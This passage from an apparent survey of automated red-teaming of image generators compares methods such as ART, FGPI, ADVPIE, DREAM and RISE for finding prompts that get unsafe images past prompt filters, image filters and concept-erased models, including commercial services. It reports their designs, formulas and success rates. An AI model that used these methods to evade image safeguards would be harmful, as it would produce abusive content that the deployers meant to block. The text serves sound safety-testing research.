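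For other harms, the results depend on some weak detectors. RPG-RT reached 62.4% for violence against the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, as measured by Q16. The 69.4% for discrimination on the same system doesn't show that the images were discriminatory, because the detector classifies skin tone and the team counted faces with darker skin as unsafe. The published 31.3% for nudity on DALL-E 3 mostly disappeared when Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the test with a calibrated judge.

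The clearest benefit of training is that the writers also work on new prompts. Cao and colleagues tested the trained writers on 94 I2P prompts not used in training. The success rate against Stable Diffusion's image filter was 37.9%, compared with 43.2% on the training prompts, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate barely changed. The writer took about two seconds per new prompt and didn't query the target, although a tester still has to generate an image to find out whether the prompt works.

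In a comparison that appears to cover 30 starting prompts, training took about 24 hours and 9,000 target calls. FLIRT, as Cao and colleagues ran it, needed 1,000 calls and more than an hour for each starting prompt. By these figures, training uses fewer calls than FLIRT when there are more than nine starting prompts, but a tester who needs only one general search would make far fewer calls with FLIRT.

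### When there is too little to learn from

All these methods need some successes, or at least some differences in reward, before they can improve. If no version of any prompt produces an unsafe image, RPG-RT can't train its scoring model, and Cao and colleagues suggest making image pairs by hand. If the target refuses everything, RPG-RT has nothing to rank and training stops, so they suggest adding milder prompts or replacing sensitive words. They write that neither case came up, even with commercial services. But a weak detector can hide a lack of real successes by flagging safe images as unsafe.

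Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how quickly the training signal disappears as a filter gets stricter. They ran an open generator, FLUX.2, behind OpenAI's moderation filter and changed only the filter's threshold. At a permissive setting, 1,444 calls produced 51 images that their calibrated judge counted as unsafe, a rate of 3.5%. At a strict setting, 1,550 calls produced three, a rate of 0.2%.

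If a tester used GRPO with groups of eight and rewarded only full successes, about one group in four would contain a success at the permissive rate, and about one in 65 at the strict rate. The other groups would give the prompt writer no training signal. GenBreak reduces this problem by giving blocked images a reward, which requires gray-box access. Partial credit from the judge also helps, but only if the target returns an image.

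Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether a prompt writer could train on an easier surrogate system and then move to the real target, by training at the permissive threshold and testing at the strict one. The success rates of the FGPI-style and curiosity-driven writers trained with the calibrated judge fell from 8.3% and 13.0% of images to 0%, although the generator was the same. Training directly at the strict setting also gave 0%.

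Cao and colleagues' results show the same weakness when the type of safeguard changes. Each row of the table gives the results for a prompt writer trained on one system, and each column gives the system they tested it on.

| Trained on | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its image filter | Stable Diffusion 2 | Safe Latent Diffusion, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its image filter | 43.2% | 51.5% | 23.8% |
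| Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.5% | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 4.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% |

The writers trained on systems without a filter did badly on systems with one, probably because they had learned to write prompts for strongly explicit images, which filters catch. The writer trained with a filter kept more of its success on other systems. A surrogate should therefore include every kind of safeguard the tester expects in the real target. Wang and colleagues did this with GenBreak and credit it for part of their success on three commercial services, where 30% to 70% of the nudity prompts worked. However, those services may have had much looser filters than the strict setting above.

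Training on stored results saves target calls but doesn't solve the problem either. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained prompt writers with a version of GRPO on the stored results of an 11,500-call search. After training, one writer, an in-house model, succeeded with 6.8% of its prompts on the local system, up from 3.9%. On DALL-E 3 its success rate was 5.4%, compared with 6.2% before training, a difference small enough to be chance. A public model given the same training didn't improve even on the local system.

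A tester can check for this problem before training by sending a few hundred of the untrained writer's prompts to the real target and having people review any successes. If none of 300 prompts succeeds, the success rate is probably below 1%, which would mean that fewer than 8% of groups of eight prompts contain a success.

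## Using vision-language models to read the images and guide the rewriting

FLIRT, GenBreak and RPG-RT reduce each picture to a score or a rank before using it to guide the prompt writer. Suppose two prompts in the umbrella search both score 0.05, but one produced an empty square in sunshine and the other a crowd in a downpour, with people holding newspapers over their heads. The crowd is much closer to a find. A vision-language model can describe both pictures, and the prompt writer can use the descriptions to decide what to keep and what to change.

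If a model can also explain after one image why a prompt fell short, the search may need far fewer calls to the target generator than reinforcement learning does. That depends on whether the explanation is right and whether the prompt writer can act on it.

### Who passes what to whom

*ART* uses two models with 7 billion parameters each, a vision-language model (LLaVA) called the Guide and a language model (Llama 2) called the Writer. The tester picks a category of harm and some keywords, and the Writer rewrites a bland starting prompt to fit them. In each round, the target model generates one image. The Guide receives the image, the prompt and the category, and writes advice on bringing the image closer to the category. The Writer then uses the prompt and the advice, without access to the image, to write the next prompt.

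Separate classifiers evaluate the results only after the last of 50 rounds. Four check the prompts, the target model generates five new images for each prompt that passes, and six more classifiers check the images. The Guide and the Writer never receive the classifiers' judgments of whether a prompt succeeded. To save memory, both work from the latest prompt alone, so the search can find something useful in round 10 and lose it by round 12.

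The *ART* team trained both models on benign-looking prompts it had collected from a public gallery. The roughly 15,600 entries contain only 8,183 different prompts, because one prompt could count in several categories. The team randomly paired prompts from different categories, and Llama 3 wrote general advice for turning one into the other, a task GPT-4 refused. The Guide learned to write such advice, then wrote more to train the Writer. But two random prompts usually have little in common, and general advice can't turn one into the other. The Writer may have learned to ignore most of the advice and produce something typical of the category.

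Xu and colleagues criticize *ART* for relying on several models and lacking a feedback mechanism, and FLIRT for using simple scores without any understanding of the image. The complaint about *ART* is overstated, since the Guide's advice is a form of feedback, but neither the Guide nor the Writer receives a verdict during the search. Their method, FGPI, uses one vision-language model, again LLaVA, for the whole job. Each round, classifiers label the prompt and the image as safe or unsafe. LLaVA receives the prompt, the image and both labels, describes how the image falls short of the goal, writes instructions for changing the prompt, and then rewrites it.

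To train the model, Xu and colleagues built more than 6,000 example conversations that follow these three steps. A larger language model wrote the reasoning from a written description of each picture. When a prompt had failed, the larger model improved it. When a prompt had worked, the larger model wrote a harmless version to serve as the starting prompt, with the successful prompt as its improvement. Fine-tuning took about three hours on two graphics processors.

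ADVPIE, the method of Ma and colleagues, does no training. LLaVA writes the prompts, and Gemma 3, a small Google vision-language model, judges each prompt and the resulting image separately. For both, it returns a safe or unsafe label, a harm score from −1 to 1, a category and a written reason. The program adds a list of the prompts that have produced the most harmful images so far and a comparison of the last two attempts. LLaVA receives all of this along with the image.

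| | *ART* | FGPI | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the image | Trained Guide | Trained writer | Frozen judge and frozen writer |
| What the writer receives | Last prompt and written advice | Last prompt, image and safety labels | Image, scores, reasons, best finds and a comparison with the last step |
| When verdicts arrive | After the last round | Every round | Every round |
| Memory of earlier rounds | None | None | Best finds and a score for each token |

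### Shifting the odds of each word

ADVPIE also changes how the writer chooses its words. After each round, the program scores the attempt with the rule that Ma and colleagues also used for FLIRT, which rewards a harmful image and penalizes a harmful prompt, and gives that score to every token in the prompt. Over many rounds, each token builds up an average, s̄. A language model assigns a number called a logit to every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. ADVPIE adjusts the logits as the model writes:

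new logit = old logit + 0.5 × s̄ × σ × d

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logits at that point in the text, and it keeps the adjustment in proportion for different writers. The factor d discourages repetition. For tokens with a positive average, d is 1 / (1 + 0.5n), where n is the number of times the search has used the token. For all other tokens, d is 1.

If "rain" has an average score of 0.6 after two uses and σ is 3, its logit rises by 0.45, which multiplies its odds by about 1.6. After eight uses with the same average, the factor falls to 1.2, so the search gradually relies less on a word that works. The odds of "sunny," with an average of −0.4, fall by almost half, and repeated use doesn't reduce the penalty. If the target refuses a prompt, the program also penalizes the prompt's tokens, so refusals help guide the search even though they produce no image.

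The method gives every token in a prompt the same score, which is a crude way to assign credit. When a prompt succeeds, "the" gets as much credit as "rain", and a word can get a bad average just because it appeared in two failed prompts. Each search runs for only 20 rounds, so many averages come from a few prompts.

### What the searches found

*ART* tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with 255 prompts in each of seven categories. A prompt succeeded if no text classifier flagged it and at least one image classifier flagged at least one of its five images. The success rate over all prompts was 56.3% on version 1.5, 57.9% on version 2.1 and 63.3% on the larger XL.

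These rates depend heavily on the rule that one flag counts as a success. When the team ran ordinary photo captions through the same test as a control, 6.3% of them succeeded. This is low, but everyday scenes are an easy test for false alarms. The prompts for violence and illegal activity often produced pictures of guns, wars and ruins, and a classifier could flag a ruined street that few people would call harmful. A flag also counted regardless of its subject, so the rate for "harassment" includes pictures that the classifiers flagged for violence.

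On FLUX, 64.3% of *ART*'s prompts succeeded, compared with 47.5% of 255 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, which Google collected from the public. The comparison favors *ART* because its Guide saw FLUX's images during the search and the volunteers did not. *ART* also reports a few unsafe images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney but gives no success rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues later ran the original *ART* models against an open generator behind a strict moderation filter and found no human-confirmed violations.

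The Writer also picked up the biases of the gallery it learned from. Its prompts for "hate" tended to involve particular countries and religions, and its prompts for "violence" mostly involved particular races. The results of such a search would reflect the stereotypes of one website's users, and a developer who relied on it could miss other failures.

Xu and colleagues tested FGPI on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 560 seed prompts from the *ART* collection. Within three rounds, 76.6% of the seeds led to a prompt that passed the text classifiers and produced a flagged image, compared with 50.9% for *ART* and 31.8% for FLIRT. FLIRT produced flagged images from 70.0% of its prompts, but the text classifiers rejected many of those prompts.

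The gap between FGPI and *ART* comes partly from the number of tries. FGPI checks each attempt and stops when one succeeds, while *ART* does not check for success during its search. After one round, FGPI had succeeded on 47.1% of the seeds, slightly less than *ART*'s total.

A bigger doubt is whether FGPI's gains come from its rewriting. With no rewriting, 28.0% of the seeds succeeded. If a tester instead replaced each failed prompt with a new one from the same gallery, with the same 28.0% chance each time, the success rate would climb almost exactly as FGPI's did.

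| Rounds | FGPI | Fresh gallery prompt each round (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 89.3% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 97.3% |

The calculation assumes that FGPI's figures include the seeds that worked unchanged. If they don't, FGPI looks somewhat better. FGPI also had the harder task of repairing each failed prompt instead of replacing it. Repair matters to a tester who wants one particular scene, but FGPI doesn't check whether rewriting preserves the scene. For a tester who wants any unsafe picture, the results don't show that reading the images helped. An experiment with fresh prompts would settle the question and needs no new software.

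FGPI's result on DALL-E 3 raises a similar problem. Of 140 runs, 56.4% succeeded on the first prompt, before any feedback, and 85.7% succeeded within three rounds. For sexual content, where OpenAI's safeguards appear to be strictest, feedback raised the number of successes from 5 to 6 out of 20. Most of the gain came in the categories where classifiers and people disagree most, and Kharlapenko and colleagues' calibrated judge rejected most of a similar system's successes.

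Ma and colleagues compared ADVPIE with *ART* and FLIRT on four open models, two of which had extra safety training. Each cell gives the share of prompts that passed OpenAI's text moderation and produced a flagged image, first with Gemma as the judge and then with LLaVA Guard.

| Target | *ART* | FLIRT | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 21.3% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 24.1% | 30.5% / 24.7% |
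| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 21.4% / 14.7% | 30.0% / 21.1% | 32.5% / 23.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.1% / 34.4% | 50.1% / 43.4% | 57.8% / 45.4% |
| FLUX | 43.8% / 31.4% | 49.3% / 40.5% | 58.7% / 49.6% |

ADVPIE's success rate on FLUX is about nine points higher than FLIRT's with either judge. On the other three models, its lead is 2.5 points or less with LLaVA Guard as the judge, and FLIRT is ahead on one of them with Gemma. Human annotators also ranked ADVPIE first, though they counted far fewer of its attacks as successful than the automated judges did. On the commercial Stable Diffusion API, the success rates with Gemma as the judge were 50.5% for ADVPIE, 40.1% for *ART* and 38.3% for FLIRT.

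FLIRT beat *ART* on every open model here, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues changed FLIRT's score to favor prompts that pass the text filter, though the two teams also used different filters and judges. A search that never describes the images can apparently outperform one that does if its score favors such prompts.

### Which part of the feedback helps

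Ma and colleagues removed parts of ADVPIE and repeated the search for sexual content on the safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used Gemma to count the successes.

| Version of ADVPIE | Success rate | Prompts that passed text moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.7% | 54.8% |
| Without the shifts in token odds | 24.5% | 45.2% |
| Without the judge's written reasons | 30.5% | 47.2% |
| Without the best finds and last-step comparison | 21.8% | 37.8% |
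| Without any of this feedback | 27.3% | 48.3% |

Removing the best finds and the comparison hurt performance more than removing all the feedback. Ma and colleagues suggest that without examples of success, the writer drifted toward prompts that were either useless or openly explicit. The last column supports this, since text moderation rejected more than 60% of those prompts. Written reasons alone seem to be poor guidance. A model that reads why a picture wasn't harmful enough may write a more openly harmful prompt, which the filter catches.

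The result is weaker than it looks in the table. Each version appears to have produced 600 prompts, so the surprising gap is between 131 and 164 successes. Prompts from the same search resemble each other, so chance alone could produce much of that gap. The experiment also covers only one category on one model.

The larger differences are more reliable, and they indicate how much reading the images helps. The written reasons, which only a model that understands the picture can supply, added about 7 points. The list of best finds and the comparison added 16, and the shifts in token odds added 13. Those two parts need a score for each image but no description. Most of ADVPIE's advantage therefore seems to come from remembering what worked, as it does in FLIRT and ICER.

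The results for ICER, which uses neither a vision-language model nor a team of agents, are evidence against adding more models. Chin and colleagues compared ICER with APGP, in which GPT-3.5 writes the prompts and a GPT-4 model with image input scores the pictures. Each method made one pass through the prompts, with five tries per prompt. Against the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, ICER succeeded on 38.4% of the nudity prompts and APGP on 20.4%. ICER also did better in the other seven comparisons, which covered nudity and violence on four protected models. APGP cost about $140 in fees.

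But this comparison changes the models as well as the design. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have much stronger safety training than the small open model in ICER, and Chin and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model a poor red teamer. APGP might do better with a writer model that has weaker safety training. Ma and colleagues report the same obstacle, with GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini refusing to act as the writer.

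The research therefore relies on models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, which read images much less reliably than the leading models of 2026. A stronger reader might give advice worth far more than 7 points. No experiment here varies only the quality of the reader while keeping the writer and its memory the same, and a tester would need that comparison before paying for a stronger reader.

For now, a memory of successes with a calibrated judge is the better thing to add first. An image description is most likely to be worth adding when the target returns many near misses that the judge scores alike, as with the crowd under the newspapers.

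### Shared blind spots, cost and errors in the chain

In ADVPIE, the same Gemma model guides the search and decides which attacks count as successes in the main results, so its mistakes go undetected. *ART* has a less obvious version of this problem. Three image classifiers selected its training data, so the Writer learned from pictures that those classifiers flag. The same three are among the six classifiers that judge the final results. The team added the other three to reduce this bias, but an image counts as a success if any one classifier flags it, so the extra classifiers can only raise the count. Requiring a flag from a classifier that had no part in the training would have been a stricter test.

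Each extra model also adds time. A round takes about 20 seconds in both *ART* and ADVPIE, but only *ART*'s figure includes generating the image. Each setup uses four graphics processors when the target runs on the same machines. At 20 rounds for each of 330 seed prompts, ADVPIE's own models need almost 37 hours per target if the searches run one after another. This can be worthwhile when the target is a commercial service that charges for every image, because the extra computation happens between calls and doesn't add to the fees. With a free downloadable model, a tester could use those hours to generate more images instead.

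Errors also pass from one model to the next. Suppose the Guide describes a picture correctly 80% of the time, gives useful advice on 80% of the pictures it gets right, and the Writer follows good advice 80% of the time. Then only about half the rounds work as intended. In *ART*, the Writer can't catch a bad description because it never receives the picture. In FGPI and ADVPIE the writer does receive it, but a small model may well follow a confident, wrong explanation anyway.

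Keeping a list of the best finds can make an error last. If ADVPIE's judge mistakes a mushroom for an umbrella and scores it highly, the prompt joins the list and its words become more likely in later rounds. *ART* discards such mistakes as quickly as its successes. A tester can limit the damage by checking each entry with a second judge before it joins the list, and by comparing a sample of about 50 descriptions with their pictures before the search starts. If a fifth of the descriptions are wrong, the advice based on them will be unreliable too.

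All three designs read one image per round. ADVPIE generates several images and passes on the one its judge scores highest, which gives the writer a clear example of success but doesn't show how rare that success was. Adding the number of flagged images to the feedback would fix this without extra calls to the target model.

Reading images also doesn't help when a service refuses the request or withholds the image, because the vision-language model then has only the prompt to comment on.

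## Searching when the system almost never fails

A feedback loop improves by building on its successes, but against a well-defended product it has none to begin with. This is the cold-start problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, for example, the product has both a prompt filter and an image filter. An outsider who tests such a system gets mostly refusals and harmless pictures, so nearly every attempt scores zero. FLIRT then keeps the same four examples, reinforcement learning has no higher-scoring prompt to reinforce, and a vision-language model often has no picture to describe.

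### How many calls it takes to see one failure

If 0.1% of a prompt writer's attempts produce an unsafe picture and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts produce at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

| Calls to the target | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,302 | 90% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

The tester needs about 3,000 calls for 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. At six seconds a picture, making the calls one after another takes five hours.

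One failure is also too few to train on. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained their FGPI-style writer on data with 51 successful attacks, and collecting 51 at a rate of 0.1% would take about 51,000 calls, or three and a half days. False alarms make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, 3,000 calls produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures.

To find rare failures, two recent methods go beyond searching for one prompt at a time. DREAM trains a language model to produce a range of problematic prompts, and RISE evolves general instructions for writing them.

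### DREAM's objective

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, which appeared at the IEEE S&P security conference in 2026, start from the set of all prompts that make the target fail. They treat it as a probability distribution q, in which prompts that work well have a high probability, and they want the writer's own distribution p to match it. Nobody has a representative sample of q, so the team describes it indirectly. An energy function E gives each prompt x a number that is low for the prompts a tester wants and high for the rest:

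q(x) = exp(−β × E(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly low energy raises a prompt's probability. With this formula for q, the KL divergence between p and q becomes the average of log p(x) + β × E(x) + log Z over the writer's prompts. The last term never changes, so the team can drop it. Dividing by β and splitting the energy into two parts gives the training objective, which the program tries to make as small as possible:

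average of [ E_harm(x) + λ × E_similar(x) + (1/β) × log p(x) ]

E_harm is the negative of the similarity between the picture and a written description of the harm, as measured by the vision-language model BLIP-2, so a closer match gives a lower value. E_similar is the average similarity between pairs of prompts in the same batch, so a varied batch gets a lower value. The last term penalizes a prompt-writing model that puts most of its probability on a few prompts.

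In the umbrella search, one version of the writer might produce only rainy streets, with an average match of 0.40 and an average similarity of 0.80. Another might mix streets, terraces and beaches, with a match of 0.36 and a similarity of 0.50. Without the last term, a λ of 0.2 gives the first version a total of −0.24 and the second −0.26. Lower is better, so the search favors the varied version. With a λ of 0.1, the totals are −0.32 and −0.31, which slightly favors the repetitive one.

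The harm score helps with a cold start because it changes gradually. A safe picture that comes slightly closer to the description improves the objective, so training can begin before any prompt succeeds. This works best when the generator returns a harmless picture, because if a filter blocks the request, the program gets a black image, and all black images score the same.

### Training without the target's gradients

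To calculate exactly how each weight in the writer affects the final picture, the program would have to store every intermediate step of image generation. Li and colleagues estimate that a batch of 32 pictures would need more than two terabytes of graphics memory. Some filters, such as word lists, have no gradient at all. They therefore estimate the direction by experiment:

estimated gradient = [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / (2ε) × Δ

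Here θ stands for the writer's weights, Δ for a random change to all of them, ε for a small step size, and L for the objective. The program makes two copies of the writer, one with its weights moved slightly along Δ and one with them moved slightly the opposite way. Each copy writes a batch of prompts, the target generates images from them, and the program computes L for each batch. It then moves the writer's weights toward those of the copy that did better.

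A single comparison is noisy because both the prompts and the pictures are partly random. The program therefore averages four comparisons at the start and halves the number every ten steps until one remains. It also carries part of the previous direction into each update. With about the same training time, the success rate was 76.0% with these two changes and 47.7% without them.

Training took about 300 steps and 12 hours. Judging by the settings, it used roughly 20,000 images, less than a third of what AutoPrompt or GenBreak appears to need for one kind of harm.

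Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same target, adapting curiosity-driven red teaming. This method averaged 47% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and took twice as long. They suggest that when most prompts fail, the few lucky ones get very large rewards and the writer starts repeating them. Under GRPO's formula, for example, if one prompt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. DREAM instead compares whole batches and doesn't reward prompts individually. Their explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it separately and probably tuned its own method more carefully than the rival.

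### DREAM's results

Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, wrote the prompts. After training, it produced 1,024 of them, and the target generated three images from each. A prompt counted as a success if MHSC, a classifier that scores each kind of harm separately, flagged at least one image. The table covers sexual content. CA, ESD and RECE are versions of Stable Diffusion from which researchers tried to remove that concept. The next-to-last column gives the highest success rate among ten existing methods and prompt collections.

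| Target | Real users' prompts (I2P) | FLIRT | Best alternative | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| CA | 11.7% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| ESD | 9.5% | 17.1% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| RECE | 7.5% | 10.7% | 52.2% | 91.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its image filter | 23.4% | 26.5% | 51.9% | 64.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter | 37.5% | 8.5% | 48.3% | 62.3% |

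DREAM has no real advantage on the unprotected model but a large one on the models with the concept removed. But ordinary users' prompts succeeded on at least 7.5% of attempts against each of these targets, so none of them is a system that almost never fails. The closest test to a cold start combined a keyword filter, ESD and Stable Diffusion's image filter. There, FLIRT succeeded on 2.3% of its prompts and DREAM on 37.3%.

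MHSC's false alarms probably raise these figures somewhat. On 256 of DREAM's own pictures, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. If errors at that rate were independent, 19% of harmless prompts would count as successes over three pictures, and a true success rate of 70% would appear as about 76%. Human reviewers still confirmed that DREAM finds real failures. When MHSC itself was the image filter, so that only pictures it missed got through, three of the authors counted 43.3% of the prompts as successes at a lenient threshold and 16.7% at a strict one. Those percentages match 13 and 5 prompts out of 30, so the sample may have been very small.

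Adding E_similar, the reward for variety, lowered the writer's success rate against CA from 90.8% to 76.4% and the average similarity between its prompts from 0.70 to 0.58. The team also gave the writer example prompts from existing collections of unsafe prompts, but didn't test the untrained writer with the same examples. Some of the success may therefore come from the starting instructions rather than the training.

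Starting with a writer trained on an easier system may also avoid a cold start. The writer trained on CA succeeded on 57.4% of its prompts against ESD with no further training and 68.5% after 50 more steps, close to the 72.1% from a full run. But CA and ESD are similar models with similar safeguards. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that other trained writers failed completely when only the filter's threshold changed, and that DREAM's published prompts rarely worked on DALL-E 3.

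### How RISE evolves instructions

Kharlapenko and colleagues designed RISE for the strictest commercial systems. It involves no training and searches over strategies, which are short sets of written instructions for turning a scene into a prompt. In the umbrella search, a prompt might be "commuters crossing a bridge in steady drizzle," and a strategy might be "set the scene in bad weather." A single prompt that works once in 50 attempts would usually look like a failure, but a tester can try a strategy with the same odds on many scenes, so it can still stand out.

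A public version of the open language model Qwen3-32B edits the strategies and writes prompts from a strategy, a one-sentence scene and the judge's criterion. People supply three to five scenes for each kind of harm.

The search runs 16 populations of strategies in parallel, which the team calls islands. Each starts from a different rewrite of the same short strategy. To make a new strategy, the program picks a parent from the island at random, with these weights:

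weight = σ(10 × (F − median F)) / (1 + n)

F is the parent's fitness, n is how often the program has picked it, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. The rule favors good strategies but lowers a strategy's weight each time it is picked, so that no single one dominates the island. Suppose the median fitness is 0.30. A strategy with a fitness of 0.50 starts with a weight of 0.88, which falls to 0.22 after three uses. An unused strategy with a fitness of 0.20 has a weight of 0.27, so the program is now more likely to pick it.

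The model then rewrites the parent strategy, using the parent's recent prompts, the scores and the judge's written reasons. The program first tests the new strategy with one prompt per scene and three pictures per prompt. If the new strategy's fitness is more than 0.05 below the parent's, the program stops testing it to save calls. Otherwise, the program tests it more fully and adds it to the island.

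A prompt's score is the highest score among its three pictures, and a strategy's fitness is the average score of its three best prompts. Suppose one strategy gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from three prompts and zero from nine others, while another gets 0.25 from all twelve. Averaging over all prompts gives 0.20 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which would rank the second higher even though it never succeeds. Averaging the best three gives 0.80 and 0.25, which ranks the first higher. But because this measure uses only the highest scores, it also raises the fitness of strategies whose pictures score high by chance or through the judge's false alarms.

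Every ten steps, each island sends one strategy, never its best, to another island chosen at random. This keeps one early success from spreading everywhere and making all the islands alike. Every seven steps, the model summarizes what has worked and failed so far, and all the islands share the summary.

After 2,500 target calls, the search stops changing the strategies. It keeps the best five and spends another 1,500 calls on them. A bandit algorithm, UCB1, decides which one to use next. In its standard form, it picks the strategy with the highest value of

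average score + √(2 × ln N / n)

where N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that strategy. After 100 trials, a strategy with an average of 0.30 over 20 trials gets 0.98, and one with an average of 0.20 over five trials gets 1.56. The second goes next because its average is still uncertain. Each strategy also gets new scenes every five rounds, based on the ones that scored high and low.

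### RISE's results

The table shows the results for female nudity. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its three pictures was a violation. The first column uses the calibrated Gemini judge, and the second counts only violations that people confirmed.

| Target and phase | Success by the judge | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, evolution | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| DALL-E 3, best five strategies | 24.4% | 13.3% |
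| Nano Banana 2, evolution | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Nano Banana 2, best five strategies | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, evolution | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, best five strategies | 5.1% | 3.3% |

At three calls per prompt, 1,500 calls cover at most 500 prompts, so the 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 is about 16 prompts. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from 2% to 5%. Over both phases, RISE used roughly 36 calls for each confirmed prompt on DALL-E 3 and 140 on GPT-Image-2. These figures describe the systems at the time of testing. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT Images 2.5 with added safeguards, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for version 2.6.

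A system's strictness can vary by type of harm. The rate for self-injury, adjusted for the judge's errors, was 47.0% on Nano Banana 2 and 0.9% on DALL-E 3.

The team tested parts of RISE on FLUX.2 behind OpenAI's moderation filter at the strict setting. They ran the complete method separately as a reference for each comparison and used the Gemini judge to count successes.

| Change to RISE | Success rate | Complete method |
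|---|---|---|
| Fitness averages all prompts | 0.92% | 2.87% |
| No scenes, only the criterion | 0.20% | 2.87% |
| No exchange between islands | 0.56% | 2.87% |
| Shared notes every three steps | 2.06% | 2.87% |
| Evolve prompts directly, without strategies | 0.9% | 3.67% |
| Minimal starting strategy and no guidance for editing | 0.3% | 3.67% |

Evolving strategies worked about four times as well as evolving prompts and produced about twice as much variety in wording. This is the best evidence that searching over something larger than a prompt helps. The small differences mean little, because the complete method scored 2.87%, 3.67% and an average of 4.75% in different batches. The 2.87% comes from basing fitness on the best five prompts, and using the best three gave a similar 2.4%. With four scenes, a first test takes 12 calls, so 2,500 calls allow each island at most about 13 new strategies.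 If steps are counted separately for each island, strategies move between islands only once, so it is surprising that removing this exchange caused such a large drop.

The last row conflicts with the team's statement that people supply only the criteria and the scenes. People also wrote the starting strategy and the advice on how to improve it, and without these the success rate fell to less than a tenth. RISE therefore needs someone who knows what kinds of instructions to try, though it doesn't need successful example prompts. Making more calls didn't help either. Two runs with 10,000 calls reached 4.6% and 5.6%, about the same as the 2,500-call runs.

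### How to read a search that finds nothing

If n independent attempts produce no unsafe pictures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. For a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 4 million unsafe ones, if users wrote the same kind of prompts as the tester. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that doctors use a similar method to report the risk of complications that haven't yet occurred.

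Related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 variations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 3.4. The test is then equivalent to one with about 880 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

The rule of three doesn't apply at all to a feedback loop, because each prompt depends on earlier results. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that a whole search counts as one trial, however many calls it makes. What an empty search shows then depends on two probabilities: how often it would find a failure in an unsafe system (q₁), and how often it would report one in an acceptably safe system (q₀). After an empty search, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

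(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the system had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the search. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 10%. If q₁ is only 0.05 and q₀ is zero, the chance falls only to 49%, so finding nothing is almost no evidence of safety. These values are illustrative, and q₀ is hard to measure in practice.

On DALL-E 3, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt found no violations, and a developer who had run only those three could have concluded that the system was safe against nudity prompts. RISE, however, got confirmed violations from 13.3% of its second-phase prompts. The choice of writer can matter as much as the choice of method. For graphic violence on DALL-E 3, RISE found too few useful violations with Qwen3 as the writer, so the team switched to GPT-4.1, which reached an adjusted rate of 5.4%.

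Software testers have long faced the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will trigger new behavior. If a search finds no unsafe images but is still producing new kinds of scenes when the budget runs out, that is weaker evidence of safety than if it had stopped producing anything new. Any such estimate covers only what the tool can produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an app that fails only when the battery is low. Similarly, a search that sends only text can't find a failure that occurs when a user uploads a photo for editing.

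Near misses give more information than a count of zero failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query to a language model produces a harmful reply, then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. For an image generator, a tester would have to estimate each probability by generating many images from the same prompt, which takes a lot of computation when the probability is low.

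Kaur's most practical recommendation is to run a positive control, meaning the same search on a system known to fail. An easy control isn't enough, since SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt had all done well against open models. A developer can make a harder control by deliberately weakening one safeguard in a private copy of the product. Suppose the search finds that planted fault in six of ten fresh starts. If the real product had a fault equally easy to find, all five of five fresh starts would miss it only 1% of the time.

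## Checking whether the search has collapsed onto a few failures

A search can produce hundreds of unsafe pictures that all come from the same fault. Collapse is easy to miss because the success rate usually rises while it happens. In the umbrella example, a developer who fixes the rainy streets may believe the whole problem is solved and never learn about the café terraces.

### Why a loop narrows

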